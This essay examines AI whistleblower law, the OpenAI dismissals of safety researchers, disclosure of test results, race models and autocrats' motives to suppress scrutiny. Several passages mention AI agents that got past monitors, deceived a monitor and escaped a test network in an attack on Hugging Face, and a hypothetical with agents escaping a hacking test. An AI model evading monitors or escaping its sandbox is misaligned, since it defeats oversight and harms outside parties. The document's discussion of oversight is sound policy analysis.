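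OpenAI replied the next day that the decisions were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company's investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. The company praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

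Later in October, further reports said that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. On 29 October the House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal.

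The two sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three researchers, that their safety work was valuable, and that Korbak's job included contact with METR. They disagree about whether the researchers broke the company's rules and why it dismissed them. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, and never in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for reading an executive's email, using access the company had given her for recruiting. She says that she had asked for the access to be removed, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

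OpenAI has not publicly linked the dismissals to METR. But a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which implies that such sharing was part of it.

OpenAI has not disclosed the most important facts: what information the researchers mishandled and which policies they broke. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could be a legitimate secret. Bot Mutiny found no outside review of either side's account as of 11 October. The disappearing messages do not settle the matter, because people use them both to hide leaks and to keep ordinary conversations private.

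The dismissals could discourage other employees whichever side is right, because employees who don't know which of Korbak's messages led to his dismissal can't judge what is safe to send.

### A dangerous test that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco learns that her company will soon run hundreds of AI agents through a hacking test. She thinks the agents could escape from the test network and do $50 million of damage to other companies. No American law forbids the test. She could tell her manager, a government agency, an outside auditor or a newspaper.

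Most state whistleblower laws cover only reports of legal violations, so they would not protect an employee who warns about a danger that breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as an exception. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about danger, but only from government employees.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, covers some warnings about lawful activity, but only if the danger arises from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The $50 million in the engineer's case is far below that threshold. She would have a better claim if the company had promised in its published safety framework to isolate such tests, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and protects employees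 who report violations of the law.

Her protection would also depend on her job. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a colleague in sales who overheard the same plan would not qualify.

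The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold, protecting an employee who reasonably believes there is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security. The engineer would have a good case because she can name the test, the flaw and the likely victims. A general fear that the company is moving too fast would probably be too vague. Sayidali and colleagues, who support the bill but want it to go further, point out that federal law has used this standard for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it.

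European Union law also protects only reports of lawbreaking, but it makes a wider range of dangerous conduct illegal. Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered reports of violations of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A reckless test that is lawful in California might therefore violate EU law. But the directive works through the employment laws of EU countries, so it would probably do little for someone who works in San Francisco.

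| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | EU directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the employee must have reason to believe | There is a danger from a catastrophic risk, or the company has violated SB 53 | There is a substantial and specific danger, or a violation of law | The company has breached EU law, including the AI Act |
| Whom the employee can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people with authority inside the company | Federal authorities, Congress, or people with authority inside the company | The company or the authorities; the public in limited circumstances |
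| Does it protect the engineer? | Probably not, unless the test violates the company's own framework | Probably | Possibly, if she works in the EU |

Congress has been slow to act on the federal proposal. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Senate Democrats blocked the bill on 14 July over the Iran war (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections*). In late August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen and pass the protections.

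A separate bipartisan draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the suspension covered SB 53's whistleblower rules and Congress did not replace them, employees in California would lose the limited protection they have.

Even the federal proposal would probably not have protected Korbak and Balesni for talking to outside safety groups. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research institute LawAI, who explained that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report within their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. An outside auditor is a private third party even if the company invited it in, which is a problem because auditing depends on employees answering questions frankly. Lawmakers could extend protection to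 employees who talk to approved auditors, much as the Right to Warn signatories wanted a way to raise concerns with an independent expert organisation.

### The case for confidentiality

Bullock did not know of any law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably should not be one. Caution is reasonable because a detailed account of how agents got past a company's monitors could help hackers do the same, and details of a model's architecture could save a competitor months of work. Employees can also be wrong, especially when they see only part of a project, and a company cannot easily undo the damage from a false alarm in the press.

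Leaks could also make safety work harder. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement on the dismissals, which said that the company could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". Managers who expect safety staff to pass on secrets may withhold information from them, even though they are best placed to notice a danger.

A confidential report to a regulator avoids much of this. The regulator can demand the logs, hear the company's side and keep trade secrets out of the newspapers. An employee who only wants the problem fixed may also prefer this. Confidential reporting doesn't require a free press, whether the report goes to a regulator or through a company's internal channel. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to send the employee monthly updates on the investigation.

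Confidential channels depend entirely on whoever receives the report. A regulator needs enough expertise to understand the warning, the power to stop the test and the will to use it. It must also act quickly. The EU directive generally gives authorities three months to tell a whistleblower what they are doing about a report, and the engineer's test would be long over by then. If the authorities do nothing, confidentiality also hides their failure. The directive partly addresses this by protecting people who go public when the authorities have not acted in time, or when there is an imminent danger to the public.

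In the United States, publicity has sometimes made up for weak legal protection. Kokotajlo kept his shares because journalists had embarrassed OpenAI, and after the dismissals of 2026, opposition politicians demanded an explanation from the company. Both the journalists and the politicians depended on freedoms that autocrats restrict. But publicity is an unreliable substitute for legal rights, since it helps most when a case is newsworthy and the company cares about its reputation. An unknown engineer with a technical complaint may attract no attention.

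## What do published results and open criticism add, and when do they increase the danger?

A confidential audit has only a few readers, and they mostly have to trust the auditor. When a developer or an auditor publishes a result, outsiders can repeat the test, compare the company with its competitors and point out mistakes. They can also act together on what they read, because each knows that the others have seen it too. But competitors and criminals can also read the result, and some published information makes a disaster more likely.

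### Repeating and comparing tests

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that o3, an OpenAI model designed for step-by-step reasoning, was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models. Two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, did worse in simulated attempts at misuse. Anthropic could not have made the comparison with o3 by testing only its own models, and it had a commercial reason not to publish it.

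Outsiders can seldom check a developer's claims so thoroughly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on a 100-point scale for what they disclose about how they build their models, how the models behave and how people use them. Most companies publish many evaluations, but often with too little detail for anyone else to reproduce them. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

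The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changes in method may explain some of the fall, since Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators, assessed several new companies, and had to gather the information for six companies themselves. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM scored 95, so near-complete disclosure is commercially possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that reported AI incidents are increasing, while results on responsible-AI tests are still rare for frontier models.

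The latest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks. Seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June.

| Company | Information sharing | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B− | C |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
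| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| Mistral | D− | F |

The three companies that failed overall are American (xAI), Chinese (DeepSeek) and French (Mistral), so a free press at home is not enough to make a developer open or careful. The information-sharing grade is also only a rough measure of disclosure, because a company that published every test result could still lose marks for its political positions. The grade's ten indicators include whether a company publishes its models' instructions and reports serious incidents, but also whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence and how it engages with proposed safety laws.

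More fundamentally, the experts could grade only what they could see. Four of the nine companies did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. An index can therefore expose a company that publishes little, but detecting false reports still requires the kind of access that METR had at OpenAI.

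More disclosure is not always more useful. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should first ask who will read a report and what decision it might inform. It cites Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models, which are meant to help governments, security teams and other developers recognise similar threats. One case in the September 2026 report was a surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

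### Broken promises to pause

Outsiders can hold a company to a safety promise only if they can read it. Several AI companies had published pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model came close to certain danger thresholds. The *AI Safety Index* concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or abandoned those pledges, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They gave Anthropic the highest grade of the nine companies assessed, but still urged it to reverse the change it had made in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

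Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development. But the Future of Life Institute notes that they would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. The companies have a serious argument for this condition, because a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. However, neither company has defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Readers can find these gaps because the proposals are public, but the panel has no power to make anyone fill them.

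### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is out, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Fortune's headline gives his time at Anthropic as three years, but Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that he left after four months and gave up his shares.

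Some of Coxon's colleagues supported him in public while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Another researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years.

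By the end of that week, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for action. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes the reaction as broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI staff, and as including lawmakers who seldom speak forcefully about AI.

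Some of this activity had begun before Coxon resigned. Senator Ted Cruz mentioned a bill on catastrophic risks that he was writing with Senate Majority Leader John Thune, who had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". The Hugging Face attack had also worried lawmakers, and an election was two months away. Coxon's posts may have prompted politicians to speak but changed few of their plans.

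Congressional leaders did little. Solender found no sign that the Republicans who controlled both chambers thought the matter urgent, and the House had only four working days left before the election. Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won. They won both chambers in November, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

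New York City moved faster, and its council speaker, Julie Menin, invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) lists representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the other expected witnesses, along with Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend after Menin's office warned that the council could subpoena them. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not replied. One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay. Another would require outside validation of some AI systems before companies could deploy them in the city.

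Coxon also had critics. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender "I think he's wrong", and said people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. On the day of the New York hearing, the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accusing him of an "alarmist approach". Stan (2026) reports in *‘Panic-inducing’* that Moreno cited Coxon and Hubinger and asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings in a product that might kill them. Moreno also complained that such talk does not explain how AI can defend people against the threats it describes. His letter is mainly about how the warnings affect the public and investors, which is a separate question from whether they are true.

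Little in Coxon's message was new. The signatories of the Right to Warn letter had raised similar fears in 2024, and Moreno noted in a letter that Amodei had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. In September, the worry came much closer to being common knowledge. Anthropic's staff saw colleagues state it under their own names, and each member of Congress saw that others, including some from the other party, had noticed it. This resembles the case of the engineers who sign a protest letter only once they know that everyone has read the same newspaper. The Hugging Face attack and the election make it hard to say how much of this change was due to Coxon.

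Within three days, Representative Joe Morelle, a Democrat, also used the warning to attack Republicans, saying they "should be ashamed" of having done nothing. This is a mild form of political spillover, and a ruler who does not face elections would have good reason to prevent it.

None of this shows that Coxon was right. His central claim was about what AI developers believe, and Hubinger and Marks were well placed to confirm it. But people who work in the same company, read the same research and talk to each other every day can easily share a mistake. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and outsiders cannot check that judgement the way they could check a test result. A false alarm can become common knowledge as easily as a true one, as when savers see a queue outside a sound bank and each has a reason to join it.

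### How knowing a rival's strength can lower safety

Openness can do harm even when everything published is true. The best-known argument for this is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI.

Each team in the race has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

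A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and every team receives 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can improve its expected payoff by changing its own safety level. They do this under three conditions: the teams know nobody's capability, each knows only its own, or each knows everyone's.

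If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety from 100% to 99% would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would also add a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team wins anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams choose complete safety.

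If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is to set its safety level at half that capability. A rival who follows this rule is equally likely to have any score from 0 to 1. A team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of *s* therefore wins with probability 1.5 − *s*, as long as *s* is at least 0.5. Its expected payoff is *s* × (1.5 − *s*), which is highest when *s* is 0.75. If it wins, the chance of disaster is 25%.

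Now suppose both teams know both capabilities, and the rival's is 1.3. If the leader kept its safety level at 0.75, the rival could win by choosing any level below 0.55. The leader would have to cut its own safety in response, and both teams would keep cutting until the leader was at 0.2 and the rival was at 0 and could cut no further. The leader would then win, with an 80% chance of disaster.

If the rival's capability is only 0.3, the same knowledge makes the race safe. The leader can see that it would win even with complete safety, so it takes every precaution. Without that knowledge, it would still have chosen 0.75.

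| What the teams know | Risk in a close race (1.5 against 1.3) | Risk in an uneven race (1.5 against 0.3) | Average risk over all possible races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both | 80% | 0% | 42% |

Public information is the most dangerous condition here because the harm in close races outweighs the benefit in uneven ones. Private information can be more dangerous when the teams are less hostile and skill matters less. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 0.5, the formulas give an average risk of 67% if the teams know both capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own. The risk is always lowest when the teams know neither capability, but that is hard to arrange because an AI company can hardly avoid learning how good its own models are.

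The argument covers only information about capabilities, because the teams in the model never learn about each other's precautions. Nothing in the model corresponds to a published audit, a whistleblower or a report of a near miss. If the two close rivals could verify each other's safety levels, they might agree to keep them high. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust between teams could make such agreements possible, and they warn that secrecy can make that trust harder to build.

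### When revealing capabilities helps

The 2013 model also unrealistically assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model, a state with a lead of *d* wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 99% if *m* is 50. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

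When *m* is low, a state gains very little by cutting corners on safety, so even close rivals stay fairly careful. Public information then does more good than harm, mainly by showing weak states that they are too far behind for cutting corners to help. When *m* is high, a small sacrifice of safety can decide the race, and public information leads close rivals to keep lowering their safety in response to each other, as in the original model. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plotted example, which assumes high enmity, public information increases the danger only when *m* is above about 6.

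Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union could have prevented the Cold War missile race by credibly revealing its true strength. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials could not check this, believed they were behind, and rushed to build their own missiles. In 1961 they discovered that they had 40 and the Soviet Union only 4. However, the United States kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Evidently, a state does not always slow down when it learns that its rival is weak.

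The researchers use Sputnik, the first satellite, as an example of the opposite danger. The Soviet lead was real, small and visible, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since the researchers chose them to fit it.

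*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives another reason to tell a weak competitor how far behind it is. In its model, a state that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

Whether AI companies and governments should reveal their capabilities therefore depends partly on how decisive the AI race is, which nobody can measure directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the race to be more decisive when people anticipate rapid and predictable progress. They cautioned against hype about language models and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has been far faster than those experts expected, which strengthens the case for keeping some capabilities secret. But many capabilities are already public, because anyone can test a released model. The main secrets are about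 companies' internal models, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also show that if democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, a democracy would take fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. They base their assumption about autocracies on an analogy with military casualties, so the result is a reason to investigate how autocrats see AI disasters, not evidence that they care less.

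### Capabilities, failures and methods of attack

An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information. This risk differs a great deal between at least three kinds of information that AI developers publish: what their models can do, what has gone wrong, and how to carry out an attack.

The race models are about capabilities. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The announcement gave defenders a reason to prepare and competitors a reason to hurry, without giving attackers the model's strongest abilities or explaining how to reproduce them.

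Reports of safety failures are usually much less hazardous. In August, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A competitor can learn from this admission to watch its own tests more closely, but can hardly use it to build a stronger model. Such reports may even make a race safer. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states take more precautions when they expect a disaster to harm them more, and a well-documented near miss could lead them to expect greater harm. A full account of how agents deceived a monitor could still help someone deceive another one, but an investigator can cut those passages and publish the rest, as METR did.

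Methods of attack are the most dangerous to publish. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and web browser, and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run. Security researchers normally report a flaw to the software's maker and publish the details once a fix is available. This gives the public most of the benefits of openness after a delay, but it depends on someone fixing the flaw fairly quickly.

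### The dispute over weaknesses in cryptography

A flaw in an encryption method is much harder to fix than a flaw in a browser. The same method may protect banks, phones and government networks worldwide, and replacing it can take years. Someone who has stored other people's encrypted messages can also read them once an attack exists, whatever the owners do afterwards.

In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other attack works on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, because engineers are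 now choosing the methods that will replace older ones. If AI finds the weak candidates before anyone relies on them, people can have more confidence in the rest.

The December findings were more sensitive. OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told the US government about weaknesses they had discovered. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). On 5 December, the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they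 were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), a reply by the leading cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If another country's researchers find the same weakness next spring, defenders will have lost several months of preparation to the pause.

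The companies have good reason to withhold the attacks themselves, but they also withhold the evidence for their claim that the threat is distant. Independent cryptographers therefore cannot check that claim or start designing replacements for the right systems. The NSA is a poor substitute for independent reviewers because it has a reason to get weaknesses repaired, since it protects American communications, but also a reason to keep those weaknesses secret, since it intercepts foreign communications. The public knows about the agency's request, and can object to it, because a newspaper was free to report it.

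Developers could sometimes prove a claim without revealing the method behind it. If a company claims it can forge a digital signature, outside cryptographers could choose a message and the company could return it with a forged signature. The cryptographers would know that the attack works but not how. This test would not work for a weakness that makes an attack a thousand times faster but still too slow to carry out. The evidence for such a weakness is usually a mathematical argument, and anyone who can check it also learns the method.

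## Why would a ruler restrict scrutiny that lowers the risk of catastrophe?

A government may keep an AI finding secret because publishing it would help attackers, or because it would help the ruler's opponents. The second motive can persist even when knowing more would make the ruler safer from AI. How strong it is depends partly on which freedoms the scrutiny needs, because some threaten him much more than others.

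### The freedoms that scrutiny needs

Nobody has measured how much each kind of scrutiny depends on each freedom, so the ratings below are judgements. They reflect what auditors, employees and critics had to do in cases such as the Hugging Face investigation and the disputes at OpenAI.

| Kind of scrutiny | Speech | Press | Association | Movement | Independent courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential audit | Weak | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
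| Employee's report to a regulator | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| Public whistleblowing | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Published test results | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| Expert criticism | Strong | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |

An auditor who reports in confidence must be able to reach the company's offices and needs a court that will hold a powerful company to its contract, but has little need for a free press. An employee who goes to a regulator needs a court that will rule against the employer, even one the government favours. An employee who goes public also needs an editor willing to print the story and, in the worst case, a way out of the country. Critics depend most on freedom of association, because universities, professional societies and nonprofits pay their salaries and give them colleagues who can check their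 work.

Nearly all of these freedoms are on Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's list of coordination goods or protect something on it. A ruler who allows only confidential audits therefore gives up much less than one who allows public whistleblowing.

### Do these freedoms endanger rulers?

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs used data on about 150 countries from 1970 to 1999 to test whether providing coordination goods endangers a government's hold on power. Governments that provided these goods were significantly less likely to survive, while providing other public goods either made no difference to survival or improved it. Press freedom and civil liberties lowered an autocratic government's chance of lasting another year by about 15 to 20 percent.

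The Hoover Institution reprint of their essay also reports that autocrats suppressed coordination goods much more consistently than other public goods, and that the more a country suppressed them, the longer liberal democracy lagged behind economic growth. Except at the highest incomes, an economy could keep growing strongly while its government suppressed these goods. Governments that combined growth with suppression were much more likely to survive and less likely to democratise, at least for the next five to ten years. If these findings are right, a ruler can silence his critics without the economic harm that might otherwise deter him.

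The essay does not specify whether "15 to 20 percent" means a share of the original chance or percentage points, but the difference is small for a secure government. If a government has a 95% chance of lasting the year, losing 15% of that chance leaves 81%, and losing 15 percentage points leaves 80%. Either loss is large, cutting the government's average survival from 20 years to about five if the chance is the same every year.

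A comparison of this kind can show that autocracies with free presses tend to be short-lived, but it is much weaker evidence that a free press shortens their lives. A government that is already losing control may relax censorship as a concession and then fall anyway. The communist governments of Eastern Europe collapsed within months of each other in 1989, so counting each as a separate case would overstate the evidence. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs were writing for general readers and did not set out their statistical controls, which makes it hard to judge how well they dealt with these problems. They also studied freedom across a whole country, and allowing criticism only of AI companies might threaten a ruler's hold on power far less.

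A later study, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, examined the steps between a free press and a ruler's fall. It combined press ratings of "not free", "partially free" and "free" with an index of demonstrations, riots, strikes and revolutions. It compared the effect of press freedom on protest with that of earthquakes, because a ruler can head off most threats in advance but cannot foresee an earthquake. In states with the smallest winning coalitions, a serious earthquake raised mass protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and moving up one step in press freedom raised it slightly more.

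For leaders who relied on small coalitions, the risk of removal in turn rose by about 20 to 30% when protest grew by one standard deviation over three years, although the effect was not statistically significant in one of the four versions of the test. These effects are much smaller than those in the 2005 essay. A 30% increase would raise a 5% annual risk of removal to 6.5%, lowering the chance of survival only from 95% to 93.5%. A one-step increase in press freedom also raises protest by much less than one standard deviation. The later study may miss other ways a free press weakens a ruler, but it gives good reason to treat 15% as a high estimate.

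Even economic statistics seem to help protesters. *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* (2018) summarises earlier research by Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, who measured how openly governments report on their economies. Their index covers 1980 to 2010 and records which of 240 statistics each country supplied to the World Bank. More transparent autocracies had more protests and strikes. A one-standard-deviation increase in transparency was associated with a 38 to 61% increase in the hazard of democratisation, which is the chance that an autocracy becomes a democracy in a given year.

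The explanation is that publication creates common knowledge. When a fall in wages is published, each worker knows that the others can see it too. Published AI test results resemble these statistics more than they resemble newspaper exposés, because the results and the statistics are both technical and reach most people second-hand. But few people would protest over a model's score on a hacking test, whereas wages matter to almost everyone.

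Some AI failures could give people a grievance they don't know they have. *Conflict, Information, and Regime-Change* (Bosco, Colombo and Femminis, 2025) distinguishes between citizens' awareness of their grievances and their ability to act on them together, and media freedom affects both. People generally notice when bread costs more, but a family that loses its benefits because of a faulty model may not learn the reason until somebody publishes an audit. The family may also learn from the audit that 40,000 other families lost theirs.

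The dispute over selectorate theory affects only part of this evidence. Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 results from the 2003 book, of which 28 lost statistical significance and five reversed direction. The effect of coalition size on civil liberties shrank by at least 95%, and its effect on political rights by at least half. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of their method but ran new tests. In these, coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits.

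Both papers examine what leads governments to provide such goods. Neither tests whether providing freedoms shortens a ruler's time in power, which was the question in the 2005 study.

### When rulers gain from information

Autocrats suffer from censorship too, because they rely on officials who have strong incentives to hide problems from them. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin argued in 2009 that some autocrats allow a freer press to learn which officials are failing. *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* describes this as outsourcing the monitoring of subordinates to the media. The ruler can then reward good officials and dismiss bad ones, but the public reads the same articles and may turn against him. Chinese censors reduce this risk by tolerating some criticism of local officials while deleting calls to protest.

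Oil makes the bargain less attractive, because the ruler gets his revenue even if his officials govern badly. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, Egorov and colleagues found that higher oil prices, larger reserves and greater oil revenues all lowered press freedom scores in non-democracies, but oil had little effect in democracies.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's broader theory concerns "free resources", meaning revenue such as oil income or foreign aid that hardly depends on citizens' work. In their 2008 model, a ruler facing a possible revolution can suppress the freedoms that help people organise or win people over with more public goods. Suppression makes the economy less productive, because people also need to communicate to do business. A ruler who lives off taxes therefore tends to give way and may end up democratising, while one with plenty of oil or aid can afford to suppress.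 This is a change from the 2005 essay, which treated coordination goods as fairly unimportant for growth.

A ruler whose country has a few frontier AI companies is in much the same position as one with distant officials. The companies' managers know what their tests found and would like him to hear good news, so he has a selfish reason to want an outside check. But advanced AI could also become a free resource. If AI systems did most of a country's work and the state owned or taxed the data centres, its income would depend much less on citizens who can talk, travel and organise. Silencing them would do less harm to that income, so the economic reason to tolerate scrutiny would weaken as AI grew more powerful.

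Coups give a ruler a different reason to allow some press freedom. Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin point out in *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* (2021) that informed citizens may protest against a ruler, but may also protest to bring one back after a coup. This matters because insiders are often the greater threat. They cite a calculation that coups account for 75% of irregular transfers of power in autocracies, excluding foreign interventions. They contrast two Soviet cases. When Leonid Brezhnev's faction removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the public learned of it only after the transfer was complete. When plotters moved against Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991, partly free media helped people start mass protests the same evening, and the coup failed.

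In the model, a ruler is either good or bad, and citizens know only the odds. The ruler chooses how likely the media are to discover and report the truth. An officer then decides whether to attempt a coup, and the citizens decide whether to protest. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 70% chance that the ruler is bad. If the media are silent, the officer seizes power, because nobody will take risks to rescue a ruler who is probably bad. If the media always report the truth, there is a 30% chance they will report that the ruler is good, in which case the officer expects people to defend him and doesn't attempt a coup. Freeing the press therefore raises the ruler's chance of survival from zero to 30%.

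A ruler who faces no threat of a coup usually prefers that citizens hear no news. Good news does little for him, because citizens who aren't protesting would stay home anyway, but bad news may lead them to protest.

*Why do Autocrats Disclose?* describes a harsher strategy, in which a ruler informs the public to deter his own colleagues from staging a coup. If they remove him, citizens may see the infighting as a chance to overthrow the whole regime, and well-informed citizens are more likely to succeed.

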